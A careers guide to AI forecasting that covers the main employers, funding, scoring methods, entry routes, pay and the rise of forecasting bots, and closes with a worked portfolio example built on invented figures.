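# Careers in AI forecasting: paid forecasters and forecasting researchers

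## The jobs, the employers and the money

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and by when, how widely people and firms will adopt them, and what dangers they will bring. Governments, AI companies, investors and foundations use these estimates when deciding what to fund, build or regulate. People earn money from this work in two occupations. Paid forecasters answer questions from a client or platform by giving a probability and their reasons, usually part-time alongside another career. Forecasting researchers hold salaried jobs in which they collect data on AI trends, write questions, run panels of experts and test forecasting methods.

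One survey question illustrates both kinds of work, forecasting and research on forecasting. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the hours a human expert would need. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked its standing panel what the record would be by the end of the year. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters, forecasters whom the company Good Judgment has certified for accuracy. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the rise the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

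The researcher's job is to make an answer such as the forecaster's "3.4 hours" useful, which is harder when no benchmark exists. In the same survey, FRI wanted a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. Its researchers defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. They asked whether more than half of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, put the date at 2050.

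The researchers also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale with a maximum of 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered the same question, the rise reflects changes in their views. A job notice from FRI, *Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst*, lists this kind of work as the main part of the job: designing surveys, doing background research, writing questions and writing up results.

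Other researchers forecast by extrapolating trends instead of polling people. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, staff at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that gathers data on AI, extended the trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030 and looked for bottlenecks that might interrupt them. They then worked out what continued growth would mean for software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

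### Questions and scores

Much of this work is judgmental forecasting, which means estimating a probability by reasoning over mixed evidence when no statistical model or trend line is enough on its own. *Request for Proposals*, from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, contrasts it with weather forecasting and financial trading, which have large sets of structured data. There is no such data for new technologies or for disasters that have never happened.

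A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is settled, and these are easy to get wrong. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tried out a question on whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. "Rate" could mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year. A human superforecaster gave a probability of 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording, so the choice of reading could double the forecast.

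Once questions resolve, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Because the score squares the error, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Suppose the real chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% to look decisive can expect a worse score, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. In general, if the real chance is q and the stated one is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p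 equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% come true. Forecasters need to be calibrated, but calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half the events in a set of questions happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told the client which events are more likely. Clients pay for forecasters who can also separate likely events from unlikely ones. If a forecaster sorts the same questions into an 80% group and a 20% group, and the events happen at those rates, their Brier score is 0.16 instead of 0.25 (lower is better).

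Brier scores have two limits for anyone building a career on them. They depend on how hard the questions were, so a score means little unless it is compared with other people's scores on the same questions. They also can't be calculated until the questions resolve. A forecaster who predicts AGI in 2050 will wait a long time for a score, which is one reason researchers prefer questions such as next December's benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a typical set of questions, from a one-year survey by the group AI Digest. About half concerned benchmarks related to AI research and development, and the rest covered real-world effects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, company revenue and public opinion.

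### Six organisations

Metaculus runs a public website where anyone can forecast. It also sells tournaments and the services of its Pro Forecasters, whom it pays and who have strong records. *The State of Metaculus* (2025) reports that eight of them supplied the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with forecasts for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season. Metaculus's other partners include the charity evaluator GiveWell and the hedge fund Bridgewater. The Pros whom Metaculus profiles have careers elsewhere. Peter Wildeford, for example, co-founded an AI policy think tank and is its chief advisory executive. The company's salaried jobs are mostly in work other than forecasting, such as the product, engineering, communications and consulting roles advertised on its news page in October 2025.

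The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers co-founded Good Judgment, a for-profit company, after leading the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that called the top 2% of its participants "superforecasters". The company now owns the trademark "superforecaster". It sells forecasts and training to public and private organisations. *Forecasting research and implementation*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, describes a global network of superforecasters who work together on clients' questions.

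Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong tournament records. It takes commissions and has also published its own estimates, notably on nuclear war and AI risk in 2022. People working on catastrophic risks have used these estimates. The team's members do paid forecasting, but it has no research department to apply to.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) produces expert surveys, studies of method and conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if, say, a government adopts a certain policy. Tetlock is its chief scientist. According to 80,000 Hours' *Forecasting Research Institute*, FRI works with policymakers and nonprofits and studies how to settle questions that no one can resolve in the ordinary way. FRI's *About FRI* adds the related problem of how to reward people for honest forecasts about the distant future.

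Epoch AI publishes databases of AI models, chips and data centres, along with benchmarks and economic models. Epoch AI (2026) reported in its annual review that it had 21 full-time staff in 2025 and completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Epoch that the funder often used numbers from Epoch's reports in its own estimates of AI timelines. Google DeepMind compares its internal models using a method it developed with Epoch.

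AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, is best known for surveying machine-learning researchers about the future of their field. It also studies past technological jumps and trends in computer hardware, and publishes most of its results online. According to an undated AI Impacts page, the organisation has three regular staff and is not hiring.

| Organisation | Paid forecasting | Research posts |
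|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Yes, as a Pro Forecaster on client projects | Some, beside product and consulting jobs |
| Good Judgment | Yes, as a superforecaster | Few; mainly a business selling forecasts and training |
| Samotsvety | Yes, as a member of the team | No |
| FRI | Forecasters take part in its panels and studies | Yes, on methods and surveys |
| Epoch AI | No | Yes, on AI trends, benchmarks and economics |
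| AI Impacts | No | Yes, but very few |

### Who pays

For several years the largest identifiable source of money was one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its published grants list shows $5.5 million for Metaculus's platform in May 2022 and another $3 million in 2023. A third platform grant, of $2.75 million, came in 2024; Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* mentions that Metaculus also sold forecasting services directly. FRI received about $6.3 million over three years from December 2022 (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*), then $10.08 million over another three years in a grant dated February 2025 (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). The foundation also funded government-facing work, giving almost $8 million in 2021 to a University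 of Maryland laboratory for two forecasting platforms, according to Longterm Wiki's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*.

Coefficient Giving then closed its Forecasting Fund, which became inactive on 30 March 2026. It had planned to award $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, and took proposals until 6 February. On 25 February it told applicants that it was winding down the fund and would probably back fewer projects than it had announced. It says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

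FRI's expert panel on AI, which produced the 3.4-hour forecast, had already been funded that way, with $1.07 million from the foundation's AI-risk programme, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. The biggest grant in the field came after the closure. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support, after $600,000 in July for computing costs, without naming the fund behind either. The October grant nearly equals the $25.1 million that Epoch lists in all earlier grants from the same funder, and is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, added $451,000 in October. Funding for studying AI has therefore grown, while forecasting as a discipline has lost its own budget. People disagree about whether the earlier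 grants were well spent.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a smaller group that did research and built software for forecasters, went into maintenance mode in 2026. In the discussion under *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a commenter speaking for the group said it had mostly asked for much less than $1 million and still found fundraising hard, because most funders in its circle now focus on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk. The commenter added that two interested funders, the FTX Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund, "both closed fairly quickly". At least one new fund will consider forecasting, though *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists it as a supporting field, behind AI safety and governance.

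Client fees are the main alternative to grants. Epoch's customers have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Bridgewater, the EU's AI Office and the UK's technology ministry. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, but most of its income comes from grants and donations. Government work such as the CDC project brings prestige and a client that uses the forecasts, but public procurement is slow, and a contract for one disease season doesn't fund a permanent job.

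Forecasters can also earn money on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Alexander calls these markets a multi-billion-dollar industry as of 2026. Traders receive no wages; they profit by being right sooner than others, and they can lose their stake. They now compete with bots, AI systems that research a question and give a probability. One start-up founder told Alexander that his bot had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months, and that it could not do so again because it had already taken the easy money.

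Investors have begun to back the companies that build such bots. Mantic, in London, raised $25 million in September 2026, according to an AI-written article, Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026). These firms may hire some of the people whose work they threaten. The forecaster Robert de Neufville disclosed in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he has been working with Preseen, one of Mantic's rivals.

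Paid forecasters and forecasting researchers face different threats to their job security. Paid forecasters work by assignment rather than in a permanent post, so the risk is that the next assignment won't come, and the nearest substitute is now far cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for a bot's forecast on a question that he estimated would take a human team weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Human forecasters also have less of an advantage in quality. Wilson (2026), in *Spring 2026 FutureEval Analysis*, found that Metaculus's Pros were still ahead of the bots in September but that the gap was "nearly gone". By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that the best bots equalled or beat top humans on standard questions. Good Judgment (2026), in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, proposes combining superforecasters with AI, which may preserve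 some of the work but gives no reason to expect more of it.

Researchers' jobs depend instead on when grants arrive. FRI's income fell from $5.4 million in 2022 to $235,000 in 2023, then rose to $3.1 million in 2024, according to the tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Its spending still rose steadily, reaching $2.3 million in 2024, and it ended that year with assets worth about two years of spending at that level. The 2025 grant should fund it into early 2028. Applicants to any of these employers would benefit from asking when the current grant ends and which budget it came from. There is now more money for posts that study AI itself than for posts that study forecasting in general.

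## Becoming a paid forecaster

Most paid forecasters start by forecasting unpaid on a public platform. The platform scores their forecasts as the questions resolve, and the best forecasters may eventually get an invitation to forecast for pay. The choice of platform matters because each organisation recruits mainly from its own site. Metaculus recruits its Pro Forecasters from its users, and Good Judgment looks for new superforecasters on its public site, Good Judgment Open. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI), which collects forecasts to inform US policy research, also takes most of its Pros from its users.

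### Building a record

After joining a platform, a newcomer needs to forecast on many questions, not only those about AI. The three Pros profiled by Metaculus have all worked on AI, but also on subjects such as nuclear risk, supply chains and the war in Ukraine. Practice on other subjects probably helps with AI questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a finding that people who were accurate about one region or time span tended to be accurate about others. But those questions were all geopolitical, and most looked no more than a year ahead.

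Forecasters also need to update often. The Good Judgment Project averaged each person's Brier score over all the days a question stayed open, so an out-of-date forecast kept worsening the score. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance, news halfway through makes it almost certain, and it then happens. If the forecaster stays at 40%, their score is 0.36. Moving to 95% when the news breaks improves it to about 0.18, the average of 0.36 for the first half and 0.0025 for the second.

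Written reasoning matters because clients buy it along with the numbers. Metaculus's Pros gave the CDC both and revised them during the season as bird flu and measles spread. RFI asks applicants from other sites to send sample forecasts and commentary with proof of their ranking, so someone who has only entered numbers has less to submit.

Good scores and useful comments then get a forecaster noticed through leaderboards and tournament results. The platform's staff usually follow up with an invitation, although RFI also took applications throughout its 2025 season.

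### Who forecasts well

The best evidence on forecasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how they randomly assigned the project's volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive about 45 minutes of training in probability or none. The training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put 60 of the top performers into five elite teams.

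The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on questions open for at least a month. These figures are half the published ones because the tournament used a scale from 0 to 2, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
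| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training alone cut the average score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18% and the two together by 28%. The project assigned people at random, so training and teamwork probably caused these gains. The superforecasters' score was about half that of untrained people working alone, but some of their lead came from having skilled teammates. The project had also picked them for their earlier scores. The group didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as it would have if those scores had been mostly luck.

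The benefit of training held up over a longer period. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module of under an hour across four years of tournaments and found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. A beginner can therefore improve modestly with an evening's study.

Personal traits also mattered. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts. The best forecasters were better at spotting patterns and reasoning from examples, knew more about politics, and were more open-minded, meaning they weighed evidence without favouring what they already believed. They also spent longer on each question and updated more often. Numeracy helps with questions such as whether the oil price will pass $115 by a certain date. A numerate forecaster will check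 how far the price has to move and how often it has moved that far over a similar length of time.

Traits, working conditions and habits together correlated with accuracy at 0.64. They account for about 41% of the variation between forecasters, and the rest comes from luck and factors the researchers didn't measure. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, so the results may not apply to people without one. Frequent updating may also partly reflect enthusiasm, since the researchers didn't randomly assign people to update more.

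AI Impacts ranks past performance in the same field as the best sign of a good forecaster, ahead of effort, intelligence and open-mindedness. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from year to year. This supports organisations' current practice of choosing forecasters mainly on their records.

### Entry rules

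Good Judgment considers people for certification only after they have answered at least 100 questions on Good Judgment Open, according to Hatch in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*.

Metaculus sets no public minimum for its Pro forecasters, but it does describe the ones it has chosen. It told Hatch in July 2026 that it picks Pros on records covering several years. Every Pro had at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro had over 900. Metaculus estimated that all of them had ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the site.

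The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) is easier for outsiders to join. According to *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, it reserves a few places each season for people who have ranked in the top 50 on a similar site or who have professional expertise in a priority subject. The experts need no forecasting experience, so RFI is the most direct of the three routes for an AI researcher without a forecasting record.

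Organisations want long track records because luck strongly affects short ones. Suppose one forecaster's true Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, and the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an assumed figure). Luck typically moves the average difference by about one standard error, which is 0.15 divided by the square root of the number of questions. The 0.02 edge equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after (2 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 225 questions.

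| Independent questions | Standard error | Edge in standard errors | Chance that the better forecaster is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.021 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 100 (Good Judgment's minimum) | 0.015 | 1.3 | 9% |
| 176 (fewest for any Metaculus Pro) | 0.011 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 225 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 900 (about the median Metaculus Pro) | 0.005 | 4.0 | under 0.01% |

Even with 225 questions, the better forecaster has only a 50% chance of leading by two standard errors. For an 80% chance, they need about 450 questions. Real records also carry less information than their length suggests, because they contain related questions, such as several about one election, and a single misjudgment can spoil the forecasts on all of them.

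Large differences in skill show up much sooner. With the same assumed variation, an edge of 0.10, about the gap between superforecasters and untrained people working alone, would reach two standard errors after nine questions. Platforms need hundreds of questions because they are choosing among people who are already good, and because some of their thousands of users will score well by luck. If 1,000 equally skilled people entered a contest, about 23 would finish at least two standard errors above average.

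### Samotsvety

A few forecasters can build a reputation strong enough to attract commissions, as Samotsvety did. Its main founders were Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, according to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*. They competed as a team on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting platform later called INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that they won in 2020 with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the next team (lower is better). As individuals, the three finished only fifth, sixth and seventh that year. The team won again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the second-placed team and −0.267 for the platform's paid Pros.

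The same page lists 16 members. It gives no procedure for joining, but most who joined after the founders had strong records elsewhere. Eight are Good Judgment superforecasters, several have been Pros on INFER, and one works as a data analyst at FRI. Twelve list their Good Judgment Open scores, which are 18% to 37% better than the median for the questions they answered. Samotsvety also acknowledges luck, attributing its fourth place on a prediction market in 2022 to one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

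Samotsvety still invited consulting requests on its home page in July 2026, but its newest member profile dates from April 2024, so there is little public sign of recent growth. Forming a new team and winning a tournament may be a better plan than hoping to join Samotsvety.

### What the work pays

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) has published the clearest pay rate. According to its *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, Pros in the 2025 season earned $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of work, or $20 to $25 an hour. They had to forecast at least every two weeks, write reasons for their forecasts and attend occasional online meetings. A full year at that rate would bring in $2,400. RFI's platform was still supplying questions to a forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but that doesn't show the paid programme continues. Applicants may want to ask whether a season is open and whether the rate has changed.

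Other published payments are smaller or less certain. The Good Judgment Project paid volunteers who answered enough questions $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy. Metaculus (2026) is offering $5,000 in prizes for the Metaculus Cup that runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027. The Cup is open to anyone, and the spring edition drew 1,130 people. If that many entered again and split the prize money equally, each would get less than $5.

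Metaculus's page for Pro clients lists no fees. Alexander estimates that clients pay tens of thousands of dollars for a team's work, but that money also has to cover the company that manages the team. Few people could plan to make a living from forecasting on the basis of these figures. For most, a forecasting track record is worth more as evidence of skill when they apply for other work.

### Competition from bots

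FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, is the best test of how forecasting bots compare with paid humans. Bots and ten paid forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions about events in the coming months, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten best bots for the bot team using separate questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. It then combines each team's forecasts and compares the two teams on a scale where zero means a draw.

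The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, and by 20.03 in Metaculus's results for the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it shrank to 0.26 in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

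This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring's 99 shared questions ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. If scores keep varying that much, a lead of 0.26 points would need nearly 20,000 shared questions to reach two standard errors. A client has no practical reason to care about such a small difference, and bots cost much less.

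Individual Pros have more reason to worry than the team result suggests. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer, when four bots made the top ten. Individual rankings over one season are noisy, but a typical Pro can no longer expect to beat the best bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tests AI systems against superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems. For the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, the p-value for the difference was 0.41. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters'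 median forecast on market questions.

Good Judgment raised several objections in *Not So Fast* and in Hatch's article. FRI last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the newer AI systems have answered none of the same questions. FRI therefore compares the two groups using a statistical adjustment, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas Good Judgment sells forecasts from teams that discuss and revise them. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the randomised experiments support its point about teamwork.

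Another concern is that a bot can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the current market price, which entrants are shown. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an August 2026 critique, found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the market price and that none demonstrably beat it.

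In FutureEval, humans and bots answer the same questions at the same time. This avoids the main weakness of ForecastBench, so FutureEval's results are stronger evidence that the best bots have nearly caught up. But it doesn't test superforecasters using Good Judgment's methods. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to a contest with shared questions and equal access to information, and said in July that none had accepted. FRI planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in the autumn.

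The Metaculus Cup, where bots compete against the public, fits the same trend. Humans came first and second in spring 2026, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, de Neufville counted five bots in the top ten, including the leader. Forecasters on Metaculus had earlier put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A Cup has only about 50 questions, too few to settle who is better. Another Preseen bot was 40th in July.

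### What work is left

Human forecasters are probably still strongest on questions with little data and unclear wording, where the client needs help deciding what to ask. Hatch lists geopolitics, policy and emerging technology as examples, and many questions about AI are like this. Good Judgment says that it always keeps people involved in client work and that, in a small sample, it hasn't found language models equal to its superforecasters. Alexander mentions that large hedge funds such as Bridgewater keep trying to hire human forecasters.

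Forecasters who stay in the business will mostly work with AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. But better tools also let one person answer more questions, so clients may need fewer forecasters.

Start-ups that build bots can use forecasters as advisers and testers. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes bots that can't read some web pages, misapply probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning or miss connections that a person would make. Bot makers also report bots that treated open questions as settled and gave near-certain answers. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of an error over units. An experienced forecaster can read a bot's reasoning, find such mistakes and help work out which will recur. It is unclear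 how many of these jobs exist, and the work helps improve bots that compete with human forecasters.

People who can program may prefer to build a bot. Metaculus (2026) runs its main bot tournament three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes each time. Outsiders entered 111 bots in the spring, so the average prize money per bot was about $450, before running costs. Amateurs sometimes win. *AI forecasting in 2026* found almost no correlation (0.08) between development time and score in a survey of bot makers from autumn 2025, and some of the top ten had spent less than 40 hours. Everyone who reported at least 80 hours won something, but this may overstate the chance of winning, because prize winners may have been more likely to respond. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers again in the spring, it required prize winners to respond but made the survey optional for everyone else.

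## Getting hired as a forecasting researcher

A good forecasting record helps with research jobs, but few employers require one. AI Impacts' *Research Analyst* lists a strong record on a site such as Metaculus among the assets that many good candidates will lack. Epoch AI's 2026 job notice, *Senior Researcher*, puts earlier forecasting experience under "nice to have". FRI asks analysts to be familiar with quantitative forecasting, which someone can be without having ranked highly as a forecaster. All three organizations care more about whether a candidate can investigate an unfamiliar subject and write about it clearly.

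### What employers ask for

The most detailed job advert is Epoch AI's *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, which was reposted around August 2026 and covers six teams. Three teams study data centres, the supply of chips and AI's effects on people, and the other three work on benchmarks and trends in AI capabilities. Epoch wants applicants for every team to learn quickly, make numerical estimates from limited information, know the main AI trends and write well. A typical task is estimating what kinds of chips a data centre contains.

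Coding has become less prominent in Epoch AI's requirements. In an earlier 2026 version of its job ad for *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, Epoch wanted strong coding skills from everyone. Some teams also required regression and bootstrapping, which measures uncertainty by recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data. The August list of general skills leaves coding out, possibly because AI now writes much of the code. For *Researcher, Benchmark Reviews*, Epoch wants people who can use coding agents "without delegating your judgment". That job involves assessing at least one benchmark every two weeks and writing first drafts that are nearly ready to publish.

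FRI's work is closer to social science. Its job notice *Research Analyst* (2025) lists literature reviews, help with experiments and turning complex topics into questions people can forecast. FRI expects research managers to plan data collection, oversee the analysis and keep a team to its deadlines. It hires data analysts separately to run the statistics, make charts and help design experiments, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Data Analyst / Senior Data Analyst*. On AI chips, for example, an Epoch researcher might estimate how many exist, while an FRI researcher would work out how to word questions about them for experts without biasing the answers.

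Metaculus has mostly advertised for people who can handle clients or build software. Its *Analyst / Project Delivery Associate* role, from October 2025, involved writing questions, preparing client reports and finding new customers. Metaculus expected most offers to fall in the lower half of the salary range, up to $115,000. Its *Research Engineer* role (2026) was for a programmer who could run experiments with AI models. That position has closed, and Metaculus' careers feed listed no openings in May 2026.

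AI Impacts has hired people from varied backgrounds, including a magazine editor, a physics PhD and several philosophy graduate students. It had no vacancies in July 2026 but still accepted applications, warning that replies might take a while.

| Employer | Post | Advertised | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Researcher | About August 2026 | $115,000–185,000 |
| Epoch AI | Senior researcher | About August 2026 | $168,000–300,000 |
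| FRI | *Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst* | 2026 | $70,000–130,000 |
| FRI | Research manager | 2025 | $85,000–130,000 |
| Metaculus | Analyst | October 2025 | $90,000–140,000 |
| Metaculus | Research engineer | January 2026 | $120,000–180,000 plus equity |
| AI Impacts | Research analyst | Undated | $90,000–120,000 |

Epoch pays the most for research. During 2026 it raised its salary ranges from $100,000–160,000 for researchers and $150,000–250,000 for senior researchers, but it has paused hiring for its main benchmarking team until the end of the year. Epoch, FRI and Metaculus let staff work remotely, though each wants their hours to overlap with those of US colleagues. FRI prefers full-time staff but will consider part-time ones.

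### How employers choose

Epoch AI describes its hiring stages in *Our Hiring Process*. Staff first read applicants' written answers with the names removed, then look at CVs. This lets them judge how someone reasons and writes before a famous university or employer can influence them. Epoch also tells applicants not to send a cover letter or photograph.

Candidates next complete a screening task that takes between 20 minutes and a few hours, depending on the role. A short task can show whether someone makes sensible assumptions under time pressure, but not whether they can complete a long project. One to three staff members then interview the best candidates. The interviewers can ask why a candidate chose a certain assumption and see how the candidate responds to a good objection.

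The last stage is a paid work test of 5 to 10 hours. It resembles the job more than the earlier stages do, because candidates have time to find data, run into problems and write up a result. Epoch grades the test anonymously, so a candidate's interview can't influence the grade.

Not every applicant will go through these stages. In a version of *Our Hiring Process* for another vacancy, Epoch AI promises to anonymise only parts of the application. That process includes the screening questions in the application form and ends with an unspecified "second screening" instead of a paid test. Neither version is dated, so the differences may be due to the roles rather than a change of policy. Applicants can check the stages listed for their own vacancy.

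According to FRI's job notices, applicants for research analyst posts in 2025 did a one-hour work test with their application, then a paid 10-hour test and three 45-minute interviews, about 13 hours in total. FRI's *Strategy Fellow*, for a post that mixes research with planning and fundraising, describes a similar process with a writing test of 5 to 10 hours. Metaculus has published less about its hiring, but it planned several interviews and a short work trial when it sought a head of consulting (christian, 2025, *Metaculus is Hiring a Head of Consulting Services*).

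### A portfolio project from start to finish

People without research experience can do a small public project to practise for these tests and have something to show employers. A good subject, suggested by Epoch's notice for a senior researcher, is how quickly the cost of running AI models at a given level of ability is falling. The example below uses invented figures.

The forecaster first has to decide exactly what to measure. The total cost of answering 100 questions from one benchmark is a better measure than the price per token, a small chunk of text, because some models use far more tokens than others to reach an answer. Only models that get at least 80 questions right count. Suppose the lowest cost was $8.00 on 1 September 2025, then $5.00, $4.00, $4.00, $1.60 and $1.00 at three-month intervals, ending on 1 December 2026. The forecaster records the model, date and source for each figure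 so that others can check them.

Costs like these usually fall by a percentage rather than a fixed dollar amount, so the forecaster fits a straight line to their logarithms. The best fit is log₂(cost) = 3.09 − 0.57t, where t is the number of quarters since September 2025, so the cost halves about every five months. On 1 June 2027, t will be 7, which gives a cost of $0.54.

Publishing only "$0.54" would make the forecast look more precise than it is. The six figures are scattered around the line, and the forecast extends beyond them. Standard regression formulas account for both and give an 80% range of $0.30 to $0.96. Even this may be too narrow. A line fitted to the first four figures would have predicted $2.25 for December 2026, with an 80% range starting at $1.23, but the actual cost was $1.00.

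Beginners often forget the base rate, or how often something similar has happened before. Over the four six-month periods in the data, the cost fell to 50%, 80%, 40% and 25% of its starting level, so it at least halved in three of them. The forecaster can average this record with the trend line's probabilities and round to the nearest 5%.

| Lowest cost on 1 June 2027 | Trend line | Past six-month periods | Published forecast |
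|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75 or less | 79% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| $0.50 or less | 43% | 3 of 4 | 60% |
| $0.25 or less | 6% | 1 of 4 | 15% |

The six-month periods overlap, so they contain less information than four separate cases would. Another forecaster could reasonably give them less weight, and the write-up should explain the choice of weight.

The next step is to write the resolution criteria. "Will AI be much cheaper by mid-2027?" is too vague to score. The $0.50 question could instead resolve "yes" if, at the end of 1 June 2027 (UTC), a named results page shows a publicly available model scoring at least 80% on a stated version of the benchmark for $0.50 or less per 100 questions. Only standard prices would count, not free trials or temporary discounts. The criteria would also specify what happens if the page closes or the benchmark changes.

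Real forecasting questions often have gaps in their wording. *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, is about METR's record for task length at 50% reliability instead of 80%. It has a series of thresholds, which is good practice. Early in the year, traders gave a 53% chance of passing 20 hours and a 5% chance of passing 50. But the wording doesn't specify how the question resolves if a company releases a model in December and METR publishes its measurement in January.

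The forecaster then publishes the dated forecast with its data and calculations, and adds later changes as updates, leaving the original intact. Suppose the cost in June turns out to be $0.60. The three forecasts get Brier scores of 0.0625, 0.36 and 0.0225, an average of 0.15. The trend line alone would have scored 0.08, so the base rate made the forecast worse this time. That is weak evidence against using base rates, because all three scores depend on a single price. A short follow-up explaining the miss would still show an employer how the forecaster deals with being wrong.

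### Other ways in

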